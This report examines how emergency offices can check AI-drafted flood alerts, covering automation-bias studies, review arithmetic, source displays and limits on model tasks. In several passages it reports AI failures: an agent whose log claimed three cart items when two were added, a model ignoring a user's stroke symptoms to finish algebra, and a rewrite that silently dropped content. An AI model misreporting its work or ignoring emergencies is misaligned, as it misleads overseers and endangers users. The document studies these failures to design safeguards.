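Doshi also measures how relevant the answer is to the question, because risky advice is especially worrying when it has little to do with the patient's problem.

On 200 invented patient questions, the largest of three related models included urgent advice in 33.5% of its answers, compared with 2% and 0.5% for the smaller two. The score doesn't measure whether the advice is correct, so we can't tell from it whether this was good or bad. Telling a patient with chest pain to go to the emergency room raises the score, even though the advice is appropriate. "It will probably pass by morning" may score zero because it contains no listed phrase, even though such reassurance could be fatal if false. The models were also small and old. Weighting by harm is still the right principle, but the weights should apply to confirmed errors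 rather than alarming words.

The same principle gives each kind of claim its own threshold. The costs in this table are invented, with one deferral as the unit.

| Claim | Cost if wrong | Minimum chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| The church has parking | 2 | 50% |
| The fairgrounds shelter is full | 5 | 80% |
| Quarry Road is open | 50 | 98% |
| Mill Lane has no evacuation order | 500 | 99.8% |

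A claim and its opposite can have different thresholds. Wrongly calling Quarry Road closed makes a family take a detour if there is another way out, but wrongly calling it open may send them into the water.

The highest thresholds are also nearly impossible to verify. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.2% of answers are wrong, an office would need the assistant to answer about 1,500 test questions without an error. Without such a test, the assistant shouldn't rely on its own confidence to decide whether to answer questions about evacuation orders.

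### Three wrong answers about Mill Lane

Suppose that at 8:50 p.m. Alder County told Mill Lane to stay indoors, and at 9:40 it ordered everyone there to leave. A resident asks the assistant what to do. It could give any of these bad answers:

- "Go to the Riverside Community Center." The center doesn't exist.
- "The county's order is to stay indoors." This quotes the 8:50 order correctly, but the 9:40 order has replaced it.
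- "The church on Hill Road has room, and Quarry Road leads there." Both statements are true, but the answer omits that nobody has checked Quarry Road for flooding.

The table shows what each check would probably catch, judging by how it works. Nobody has tested the checks on these answers.

| Check | Invented shelter | Outdated order | Missing danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten repeated answers | Often | Only if some answers use the new order | No |
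| Signals inside the model | Often | Rarely | No |
| Each claim against its source | Yes | No, if the old order still counts as a source | No |
| Second model with the full log | Yes | If it compares the times | If its instructions mention road conditions |

Adding more checks of the same kind won't close these gaps, because they tend to miss the same errors. The first three checks in the table all tend to miss the outdated order, since the model has copied a real document accurately and confidently. Three checks that each missed 20% of errors would together miss less than 1% if their misses were independent, but the misses of these checks overlap.

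Ordinary software can catch the outdated order if each order in the log has a time and a place. It looks up the newest order for Mill Lane and blocks any answer that cites an older one. To catch the missing danger, the software needs a rule that any answer sending someone along a road must include the latest report on that road and the time of the report. Quarry Road has no report, so the software would block the answer and pass the question to the emergency staff.

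## Human verification under time pressure

When an assistant declines to answer or software blocks its answer, the question goes to a person. Many messages that pass every automatic check should also go to a person. Suppose that at 9:45 p.m. the Alder County assistant drafts an alert for a volunteer to approve: "Mill Lane residents: leave now by Quarry Road. The fairgrounds shelter is open." The alert is short and clear, but nobody has reported on Quarry Road, and the fairgrounds has been full since 8:10.

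To stop this alert, the volunteer has to notice that the road needs checking, although nothing in the wording suggests it. The volunteer must then check with a source the assistant didn't use, such as a deputy near the road, and hear back before the families have to leave. The volunteer also needs the authority to hold the message, because knowing that the road is flooded doesn't help if only the director can change an alert and the director isn't answering the phone.

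People under stress can also believe they have checked something when they haven't. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (2026) describes a trainee who believed that asking for an address was the same as verifying it. Treating a second read of a draft alert as verification is a similar mistake, because rereading can catch a spelling error but can't show whether a road is flooded.

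### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Researchers first described it in aviation. In a 2010 review, summarized in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey explained it as a problem of how people divide their attention. People with several tasks tend to neglect the one a machine seems to be handling, and everyone in an emergency office has several tasks at once during a flood.

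According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, the bias is stronger in junior staff and non-specialists, and when a suggestion is hard to check independently. These conditions apply to a volunteer who has a draft alert and no deputy on the phone.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

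### Physicians who saw faulty advice

Most of the evidence on people using faulty advice from language models comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically.

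The researchers planted errors in three of the six chatbot recommendations given to half of the physicians. These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received the original recommendations. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Since three of the recommendations were unaltered, the loss on the faulty ones was probably closer to 28 points. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether faulty advice was worse than no advice.

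People can also agree with a wrong suggestion because they would have made the same mistake alone. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with an AI assistant's suggestions on the screen and some without. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it made the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant, and even if it is real, most of the agreement with wrong advice would have occurred anyway because the cases were hard. Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three from 62.3% to 74.6%.

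Reviewing a draft is closer to what an emergency office does. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, summarized in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one fixed all four drafts. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. According to epocrates, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, so they must have edited many of the others without removing the error.

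*For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Transcription errors are probably easier to catch than a language model's errors, because a wrongly transcribed word often makes no sense in its sentence, while a language model's error usually does. Omissions were harder to notice than wrong statements, as they would be in an emergency alert that leaves out a closed road.

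Results from working clinics are more reassuring than the simulations. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 patient records from 16 clinics in Kenya and found harmful recommendations from a language model in 115. In 67 cases, the harmful recommendation also appeared in the clinician's final notes, but in 118 cases the model's advice led clinicians to remove a risk from their own first notes. These effects may largely have offset each other, which would fit the results of a later randomized trial in 16 Kenyan clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that, among the trial's 9,691 patients, treatment failed about equally often with a model's help (2.2%) and without it (2.0%), and reviewers found no sign that the model had made care less safe.

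An emergency office can't count on this balance, because a family that has driven into floodwater may not get a second chance, whereas a patient whose treatment isn't working can come back to the clinic.

### When the evidence looks convincing

A model that explains its answer saves the reviewer time, but a wrong explanation can be worse than none. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be as misleading as possible, using facts from Wikipedia. Some workers saw only the claims, some also saw ten Wikipedia passages, and some saw the claims with an explanation by GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The table shows how often these three groups judged correctly.

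| What the workers saw | When the model's verdict was right | When the model's verdict was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | Not compared |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| Model's explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

Overall, workers were 74% accurate with the explanations and 73% accurate with the passages, and they took less than half as long with the explanations. But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than workers who had no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they probably didn't notice anything odd. Showing workers both the passages and the explanation reduced the harm from wrong explanations, but didn't make them more accurate overall than showing them the passages alone.

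GPT-3.5 is a very old model, and current ones would be wrong less often. Their wrong explanations may also be harder to spot.

Citations don't eliminate false reliance on models either. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, an assistant that answers questions about skin diseases and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether the cited sources supported it, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

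In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. When none of the sources seemed to support CORA's answer, the physicians kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. In the other 15, they gave up the right answer even though they had looked at the evidence and already recorded that answer. These numbers are small, and the sources may have looked most convincing on the hardest questions.

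### Dispatchers and emergency managers

An early experiment with simulated emergency calls found that the way advice is worded can make it easier to resist. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) showed 438 clinicians and 516 other people summaries of calls about men in a mental health crisis. Participants had to send either medical help or the police, and were told to choose the police only if the man might turn violent.

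Without AI advice, participants' decisions showed no racial or religious bias. The researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to recommend calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Its output was worded as an instruction for some participants ("you should call for police help") and as a neutral description for others (the model "has flagged this call for risk of violence").

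An instruction to call the police multiplied the odds that clinicians called by 2.8 and the odds that non-experts called by 3.8. When given this instruction, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The biased model's descriptions had no measurable effect on either group. But non-experts also largely ignored an unbiased model's descriptions, so neutral wording can weaken good advice too.

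An emergency office could word its internal messages to state what information it has or lacks, rather than what to do. A volunteer is more likely to find out more after reading "No report on Quarry Road tonight" than after being asked to approve "Send residents by Quarry Road." The alert to the public still needs a clear instruction.

There is little evidence from working dispatchers. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found 18 studies. Only two were randomized trials, and neither tested a language model. In one trial, software monitored calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It detected 85% of cases, compared with 77.5% under usual dispatch, but its alerts didn't significantly improve how often or how quickly dispatchers recognized cardiac arrest. Fewer than one in five alerts was correct, so dispatchers had good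 reason to doubt them. Such distrust is the opposite of automation bias, and more frequent alerts would probably increase it.

*Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026), an observational study of specialist ambulance dispatchers, identified three key decision steps in their work. It concluded that the first was the most promising candidate for unobtrusive AI help, but it didn't test a tool.

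Grist reports that an experienced emergency manager can use a chatbot to write alerts faster, but an inexperienced one in a hurry won't know how to evaluate the draft. An official who has only ever sent one alert therefore gains the most from a draft and is the least able to check it. Rob Dale, an emergency manager in Michigan, expects AI to write better alerts than such an official. He would let a chatbot draft his own alerts but would still want control over sending them.

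### Three novices on Mount Shasta

Members of the public usually have no one to check a model's answers. In September 2026, three young men used Google's Gemini to plan a climb of Mount Shasta in California. They left base camp at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and reached the summit at about 7 p.m., seven hours after the recommended turnaround time, according to CBS News' *Hikers rescued from California's Mount Shasta*. They lost the route while descending in the dark, and one injured his knee. They spent the night in a steep canyon before rescuers reached them on Monday morning.

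The men told a sheriff's deputy that they had relied heavily on Gemini for the route and the packing list. The sheriff's office said Gemini had advised far too little food and water. The office recommended calling the local ranger station before a climb. That call would have been an independent check, and the men had time to make it before they set out. But they would first have had to suspect that the packing list was wrong, which is hard for someone who has never climbed the mountain.

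Chris Flathmann, a computing professor at Clemson University, told High Country News (2026) that when a chatbot presents itself as an expert on an unfamiliar subject, the user lacks the knowledge to challenge it. He calls it "cognitive surrender" when people stop thinking critically as they work with AI. Nick Meyers, who manages the Forest Service's climbing program on the mountain, said of the three men, "I think they kind of turned their brains off."

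But Gemini didn't make them continue to the summit seven hours late, and they had also overestimated their fitness. Some search-and-rescue veterans see chatbots as the latest tool to lead people into trouble, after Google Maps and Instagram. In 2020, for example, three hikers running out of daylight on the same mountain Googled a faster way down and got lost, as KOBI-TV's *3 hikers rescued from Mount Shasta* reports.

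Rescues have not clearly increased. Meyers's office averages a dozen a year, and 2026 looked like an average year. Wyoming had recorded 312 search-and-rescue calls so far in 2026, compared with 466 in all of 2025 and 377 in 2024. Over about the same period, according to the superintendent of Grand Teton National Park in Wyoming, the share of park visitors who reported using AI for travel information rose from zero to 26%.

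These figures make a large effect unlikely, but a small one could easily go undetected. The 2026 count doesn't cover the whole year, and rescues also depend on the weather and the number of visitors. A better test would compare how often rescued hikers and other hikers had used AI to plan their trips.

### What review leaves behind

Suppose an office reviews 500 AI-drafted messages in a season, and 4% of them, or 20, contain a serious error. A reviewer who catches 70% of the errors lets six through, while one who catches 40% lets 12 through. Physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation caught about a third of errors, and at that rate about 13 would get through.

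Review also takes time. *For the record* reports that clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. At that pace, 500 drafts would take more than 37 hours, and an office with one director would have to do much of that work on the same few nights.

A better model doesn't necessarily reduce the errors in the messages that go out. If its error rate is 2%, the 500 drafts contain ten serious errors. But the reviewer now sees 49 good drafts for every bad one and may well start to skim. If the catch rate falls from 70% to 40%, six errors get through, the same number as before. Nobody has measured this decline for emergency alerts, and the experiments with physicians planted errors in 22% to 50% of the advice, so they don't show how well people catch rare errors.

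### When two safeguards share a source

Adding an automatic check could reduce the number of errors that get through. If the software also catches 70% of the errors, and it and the reviewer miss errors independently, both would miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of them. On average, fewer than two of the 20 errors would get through.

Suppose the software and the human reviewer both check each draft against last year's evacuation plan, and six of the 20 errors come from that plan. For example, a draft may wrongly name Eastside Middle School as a shelter. The software and the reviewer both find the school in the plan and approve the draft. Each catches the other 14 errors, a catch rate of 70%, but using them together catches no more because both miss the same six.

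The correct calculation multiplies the first safeguard's miss rate by the second's miss rate on the errors the first missed. Here that is 0.3 × 1, or 30%.

| Safeguards | Serious errors that get through, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Reviewer with last year's plan | 6 |
| Reviewer and software, if their misses were independent | 1.8 |
| Reviewer and software, both with last year's plan | 6 |
| Software with last year's plan, and a reviewer who phones the shelters | 3.6 |

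The reviewer in the last row catches only 40% of errors, but catches errors from the old plan at the same rate as other errors. This reviewer removes more of the remaining errors than the careful reviewer who relies on the same document as the software.

Reviewers can find it hard to notice when a check relies on the same source as the work being checked. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who supervised an AI agent as it ordered food through a web browser. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. Checking an agent's work against its own log is not an independent check, and neither is checking the Alder County assistant's draft against the assistant's own summary of the messages.

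### Designs that make checking quicker

Showing the source beside each claim is the best-supported way to help people verify claims quickly. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built for courts that rule on unpaid debts when the defendant doesn't respond. Court attorneys in Los Angeles have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. An audit of 188 court-approved cases found that 4% had major defects that should have prevented a judgment.

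The assistant suggests whether a case meets each requirement and highlights the relevant quotes and tables in the original filings. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those who worked without it. The students had more time than court staff do, so the study doesn't show how well the design works under real time pressure.

Citations probably helped more reliably here than in the CORA study because the case file is the record that the court has to judge. If the file lacks a signed declaration, the case fails that requirement. A textbook passage about a similar skin disease can seem to support a diagnosis that is wrong for this patient. A message about a shelter is closer to the case file, but only while it is current, so it needs a time as well as a source. For the 9:45 draft, the volunteer could see this:

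| Claim in the draft | Source | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Mill Lane residents must leave | County order | 9:40 p.m. |
| Quarry Road is a safe way out | None | No report |
| The fairgrounds shelter is open | Shelter worker's message | 7:30 p.m. (newer message at 8:10 p.m.) |

The volunteer can see within seconds that two of the three claims need a phone call. The blank source also shows an omission. *PaperTrail* (2026), which describes a similar display for research papers, notes that little work has examined how experts use such cues. The court and CORA studies didn't test whether showing a source's age helps people catch outdated claims.

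Highlighting what has changed since the last approved message should save time too, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from highlighting passages in a single document. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time for a task by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone didn't help. Highlighting only changes is also risky in an emergency, because the dangerous error may be in a line that should have changed but didn't. If the fairgrounds fills up and the new draft still lists it as open, that line won't be highlighted. The software should also mark any claim that nobody has confirmed recently.

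A warning about the advice itself can help people check it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial in which 72 physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's score on a benchmark and a red, yellow or green light for each case, based on ratings by three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without these cues (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so the lights may not account for the whole gain. The lights can also miss errors that the rating models share. In a flood, three models with the same outdated plan would all give Eastside Middle School a green light.

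Better displays can also make people too confident. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed one that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. A study this small could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. An office testing a new display should count the errors people catch as well as ask whether they like it.

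An office can require two people to approve an evacuation message before it goes out. No trial appears to have tested this rule on AI-drafted warnings, so the case for it rests on reasoning. A second person has a chance to notice an error and the authority to stop the message. But if both people read the same screen, they rely on the same source, and each may assume that the other has phoned to check it. It would be better to divide the work, so that one person confirms the area and the order with the county while the other confirms the road and the shelter with people on the spot.

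### Whether review costs lives

One objection to human verification is that people may drown while officials check a message. The flood in Kerr County, Texas, on July 4, 2025, which killed 119 people in the county, shows how serious delay can be, although no AI was involved. The National Weather Service had issued a flood warning at 1:14 a.m., but the county's two top emergency officials were asleep, according to their testimony (The Texas Tribune, 2025). Two dispatchers were handling the calls.

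At 4:22 a.m., a firefighter asked for an alert through CodeRED, a system that sends warnings to subscribers' phones. The dispatcher answered, "Stand by, we have to get that approved with our supervisor," according to a recording CBS News reviewed. A sergeant approved the request one minute later. The sheriff testified that the alert didn't go out for another 40 minutes, but records The Texas Tribune later obtained show that it went out at 4:40 a.m. and reached 1,113 users.

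On either account, approval took about a minute and most of the delay came afterwards, so removing the approval step would have saved little time. But a sergeant happened to be available. If the request had needed one of the sleeping officials, approval could have taken an hour or more.

In the earlier calculation, if 4% of drafts contain a serious error and the reviewer catches 70% of those errors, reviewing 100 drafts stops an average of 2.8 errors but delays all 100 messages. Review then does more good than harm if a serious error is at least 36 times as harmful as delaying one message. Sending families down a flooded road is probably that much worse than a one-minute wait, but it may not be that much worse than a 40-minute wait while the water rises.

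An office can avoid much of this choice by sending the message in two parts. The Kerr County alert told people in one area near the river to evacuate or get to high ground. It named no shelter, so a reviewer could have checked it in seconds. In Alder County, the staff could immediately send "Mill Lane: leave the creek area and get to higher ground now", because the 9:40 order already supports it. They would hold back the route and the shelter until someone has made two phone calls.

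The office also has to decide in advance what happens if the second person doesn't answer. For a warning like this one, the first person should be able to send it alone after a minute or two. An all clear can wait longer, because a mistaken one sends people back into danger, while a delay usually means only an uncomfortable night.

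## Restricting what the model may do

A reviewer can approve "Mill Lane: leave the creek area and get to higher ground now" in seconds because it contains little that could be wrong. An office can also reduce the room for error by limiting the assistant's tasks. A model that only rewords a message has fewer chances to invent something than one that works out what residents should do, but it is less useful to an official who doesn't know what to tell them.

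### Five tasks, from rewording to acting alone

The table lists five common tasks, starting with the one in which the model has to supply the least itself.

| Task | What the model can still get wrong | What the restriction rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Translate or reword an approved message | Weaken an order, drop an exception, add advice | Choosing the facts |
| Fill a template from checked data | Put a value in the wrong blank, guess a missing one | Adding new topics |
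| Summarize reports | Use an old figure, omit a danger, link unrelated events | Giving advice |
| Recommend an action | Suggest something useless or dangerous | Acting before a person decides |
| Act alone | Any of these, with nobody to stop it | Nothing |

Rewording an approved message can change its meaning, even though every fact is already in the message. A model could turn "leave now" into "be ready to leave" because the two are close in wording. Most people in Montecito's voluntary evacuation zone needed the stronger instruction. Translations are harder to check. If nobody in the office reads Vietnamese, nobody will notice that the translation of "do not use Quarry Road" leaves out the "not". Human translators can prepare the standard sentences before the flood season, so that only names and times change during a flood.

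If the shelter counts are already in a table, ordinary software can copy them into a template, so the office doesn't need a language model. A model becomes useful when the information arrives as free text, such as "fairgrounds full, sending people up to Hill Rd". The model could still misread that message and mark the church on Hill Road as full. Software can reject any shelter that isn't on the county's list, but it can't tell whether the model picked the right one.

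In a summary, the model also chooses what to leave out and how to connect the rest. Given a message that Route 9 is closed and a question about Quarry Road, it might write "traffic is using Quarry Road instead", which implies that Quarry Road is open. Requiring the model to copy whole sentences from the messages would prevent this, but the model could still leave out the most important sentence.

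A recommendation often depends on an assumption the reader can't see, such as that a road is open. The office can instead have the assistant list each route with its latest report and let the volunteer choose.

Some local governments already let AI act alone on less urgent work. In Syracuse, New York, a public employees' union sued the city over an AI service that answers non-emergency 911 calls, Grist reports. The worst mistake such a service could make is to treat an emergency as routine, because no dispatcher would know about the call.

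The order of the tasks reflects how much a model can invent, not how much harm a mistake would do. A mistranslated alert can reach thousands of people, while an experienced director may ignore a bad recommendation.

### The San Juan County flood alert

EM1, a startup that sells AI software to emergency managers, trained a model on Jeannette Sutton's research into alerts. In a demonstration, Sutton asked the model to evaluate and revise an alert that a New Mexico county had sent about flooding on the San Juan River, and it did so in a few seconds. The table compares the original alert with the revision.

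| Part of the alert | Original | EM1's version | Left for the official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | None | "San Juan County" | Confirm it |
| Danger | "Breeched banks. The water is rising." | "Floodwater is rising near [location]." | Supply the location |
| Who should leave | "EVACUATE NOW", with no area | "People in [evacuation area]: LEAVE NOW" | Supply the area |
| Where to go | McGee Park, for people, pets and RVs | "higher ground", and McGee Park for people and pets | Confirm that the park is open, decide whether to mention RVs |
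| Safety advice | None | "Do not walk or drive through floodwater." | Nothing, as this is standard advice |
| Updates | None | "Check [official update source]" | Supply the source |

The rising water, the order to leave at once and the open park all come from the original. The three blanks mark information missing from the original, and leaving them empty was the right choice. McGee Park is the only place named in the original, so a model that guessed the location could easily have described the shelter as the flooded area.

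The new version is clearer, but it also changes the content. It drops the RVs, which matters to people who live in them. It replaces the breached banks with rising floodwater, so readers no longer learn that the river has already overflowed. It also adds the county's name, which Sutton may have supplied or the model may have worked out from the park. Nothing marks these changes, so an official who filled in the three blanks and sent the alert would miss all of them.

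Marked blanks also need a rule that ordinary software can enforce: no alert goes out while it still contains square brackets. To save time, the software can offer a menu of evacuation areas that the county has already defined, though a hurried official can still pick the wrong one.

Sutton considers the new version far better, but her research went into the model, and this was one demonstration. EM1's executives say the model is already better than almost any human emergency manager. The company says that in its own tests, on scenarios such as wildfires and tsunamis, the model matches or beats people on most benchmarks.

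About a hundred government agencies and school districts have contracts for EM1, but none uses it to automate extreme weather alerts. So far they use it for planning and internal preparations, although a reseller's page, Carahsoft's *Learn How AI Can Support Your Agency's Work*, also promotes it for real-time response. Jensen and colleagues recommend an independent clearinghouse, modeled on Consumer Reports, to evaluate such products. In the meantime, an office could run the model on its past alerts and count what the model adds and omits.

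### Showing approved text word for word

In a stricter design, the model selects an approved answer instead of writing one. The office stores a set of approved texts, each with a number and a date. When a question arrives, the model returns only the number of the text that fits best, and ordinary software displays that text unchanged. This is safer than telling the model to quote the text, because a model can alter a word while copying.

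Fixed text also suits people under stress. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which paramedics handled a simulated heart emergency. Under high stress, they still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their communication, memory of the case and overall performance got worse. A resident who sees a protocol for the first time on a phone would probably benefit less, because they haven't rehearsed it.

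APCO International, a professional association for emergency communications in the United States, plans to put its protocols into a commercial tool, CommsCoach ASSIST. Its *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications* lists a June 2026 partnership with the tool's maker, GovWorx, to do this. Approved protocols keep a model from inventing content only if the tool displays them unaltered. A model that paraphrases them can still drop a step.

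The model may still choose the wrong text. The instructions for a choking adult are dangerous for a baby, but they look just as official as the correct ones. The software can reduce this risk by first asking a plain question ("Is the person under one year old?") and showing the protocol's title in large type. Hou and colleagues note that existing protocol apps can't accommodate unusual cases. Some cases don't fit any stored text, so the model needs a way to report this.

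### Choosing from a fixed list

Developers can restrict a model to a fixed list of answers as it generates text. At each step, the software gives zero probability to every token that doesn't continue a permitted answer, then scales up the other probabilities so they add up to 100%.

Suppose a model asked for the way out of Mill Lane may answer only "Route 9", "Quarry Road" or "No confirmed route". Without the restriction, it would give "Quarry Road" a probability of 60%, "No confirmed route" 5%, and other wordings, such as "Ask the county first", 35%. With the restriction, "Quarry Road" rises to 92% and "No confirmed route" to 8%. The restriction stops the model from making up a route, but it also rules out most of the answers that would have expressed doubt.

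The list therefore needs an answer for missing information, and the instructions should state exactly when to use it. Li and colleagues' simulated dispatcher had such an answer, but the form in Fadurudeen's weather study did not.

### Sending questions about current danger elsewhere

An office can also keep the model from answering the questions it is most likely to get wrong. A small program sorts incoming questions. If one concerns current danger, such as whether a road is flooded, the software shows the official warning or the county's status page instead. The model still answers questions about what to pack or how to shut off the gas.

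The program will sometimes sort questions incorrectly. Suppose residents ask 1,000 questions during the flood, 300 of them about current danger. If the program recognizes 95% of those, 15 still reach the model. If it diverts 10% of the other 700, 70 harmless questions get a link instead of an answer. The 15 it misses may be the hardest to recognize, such as "Can I drive Mum to the church?", which doesn't mention danger but depends on the state of Quarry Road.

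The official source may have no answer either. A resident who finds nothing about Quarry Road on the county's page will probably phone the emergency office. Publishing "Quarry Road: no report, do not assume it is open" would prevent many of these calls.

### What ambulance crews want

Hou and colleagues interviewed 25 ambulance clinicians from municipal, private and volunteer services across the United States. The clinicians saw possible benefits in more accurate triage, better coordination and training. They worried about reliability, legal and privacy problems, tools that ignore the circumstances of a case, extra work, and loss of professional autonomy.

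These wishes don't simply follow the order of the five tasks. Training is low-risk because an invented detail in a practice case harms no patient, and a summary might be enough to help with coordination. But a tool that improves triage has to recommend who needs care first, which puts the crew's autonomy at stake. Crews may accept such a recommendation if they can easily overrule it, though interviews can't show whether they would in practice.

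Hou and colleagues also argue that crews coordinate through situational awareness, which includes anticipating what comes next. They cite research showing that people who monitor an automated system notice failures more slowly than people who do the task themselves. If software monitors a patient's vital signs, a paramedic may therefore miss a subtle change. Step-by-step recommendations could also make it harder for a crew to anticipate how the patient's condition will change.

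This is a reason to restrict some tools even if they are accurate. For example, a tool could record what the crew does and prepare the hospital handover while the crew keeps watching the patient. Evidence on language models is still limited, because the 25 clinicians described what they expected and feared, and much of the research on monitoring concerns other kinds of automation.

### A model that keeps to its task

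Restricting a model to its assigned task can also cause harm, because the model may ignore an emergency in the same message. *MortalMATH* (Lanzeray, Meilliez and colleagues, January 2026) tested this by combining ten algebra problems with 15 situations to make 150 scenarios. The situations had five levels of urgency, from a noisy airport to a failed parachute or a cobra bite. Each message described the situation and then continued, "Anyway, can you help me with this assignment".

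Llama-3.1-8B, a small general-purpose model, refused to do the algebra more often as the danger increased, reaching close to 80% of cases at the top levels. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, almost never refused. When a user described a numb face and a smell of burnt toast, which many people take for signs of a stroke, Qwen3-32B started solving the polynomial. Reasoning models often took 10 to 15 seconds to answer, even in the most urgent scenarios, which delayed any help the answer might contain.

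The test probably overstates how often models neglect the user. It counted a response as a refusal only if it contained no boxed final answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite often warned the user to get help and then solved the problem, and these responses were scored the same as ones that ignored the danger. Some scenarios are also far-fetched, such as one in which the user is in free fall and a chatbot could do little to help.

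Lanzeray and colleagues suspect that training on problems with checkable answers causes this behavior, but acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation. Their GPT-4.1-nano result counts against this explanation, because the model behaved much like Qwen even though OpenAI doesn't classify it as a reasoning model. All the models were small and have much stronger successors, so the percentages don't describe today's leading models.

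The risk is still worth planning for, because a restriction can produce the same behavior in any model. Suppose Alder County limits an assistant to translation, and a shelter worker types, "Put this notice into Spanish. The man I'm helping can't feel his left arm." A model that follows its instructions will translate the notice without responding to the man's symptom.

An instruction to put safety first may not solve this. When Lanzeray and colleagues told the models to "prioritize user safety above all else", Llama and Gemini refused the algebra more often, but the strongest reasoning models barely changed. A more dependable method would be a separate program that checks every message for signs of an emergency and shows approved emergency text without waiting for the model to finish. It will also miss some emergencies and raise false alarms, but a false alarm delays the shelter worker by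 only a few seconds.

### When nobody can call for help

In the MortalMATH test, a model responded correctly if it declined to do the algebra and told the user to call emergency services. That answer is of little use if a flood has taken down the phone network or the user is hiking in a canyon without a signal. No published study appears to have compared answers that only tell the user to call with answers that also explain what to do if the call fails.

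Approved text can include that second part. For a flood, it might tell people to try sending a text message, move to the highest safe place and make themselves visible to rescuers. For an injury, it should direct them to the first-aid steps stored on the phone.

As with the confidence threshold, the right restriction depends on how much harm deferring would do, which is much greater when nobody can answer. The software could loosen the restriction when it loses its connection, but a working connection doesn't mean that someone will pick up, so the person also needs a way to tell the assistant that the call failed.

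Staff may also go back to free chatbots if the tool is too strict. If the county's assistant can only fill in blanks, a volunteer who needs a plan at midnight may turn to a chatbot with no restrictions and no access to the county's data.

### European law

The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for high-risk systems. Under Annex III, these include systems that evaluate or classify emergency calls, decide who gets help first, triage emergency patients, or dispatch police, firefighters or ambulances.

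The requirements for these systems don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Systems already in use by December 2027 generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. But those intended for public authorities, which would include many dispatch systems, must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. For triage software that is high-risk because it is a medical device, the requirements start on August 2, 2028.

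The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples of how the category would work. The table shows some of them.

| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| High-risk | Software that listens to a call and alerts the call-taker to signs of a life-threatening emergency; a chatbot that rates the urgency of mental health crises; a wildfire system that recommends where to send crews |
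| Outside the category | Software that transcribes calls and picks out keywords; general flood and wildfire forecasts; training simulations |
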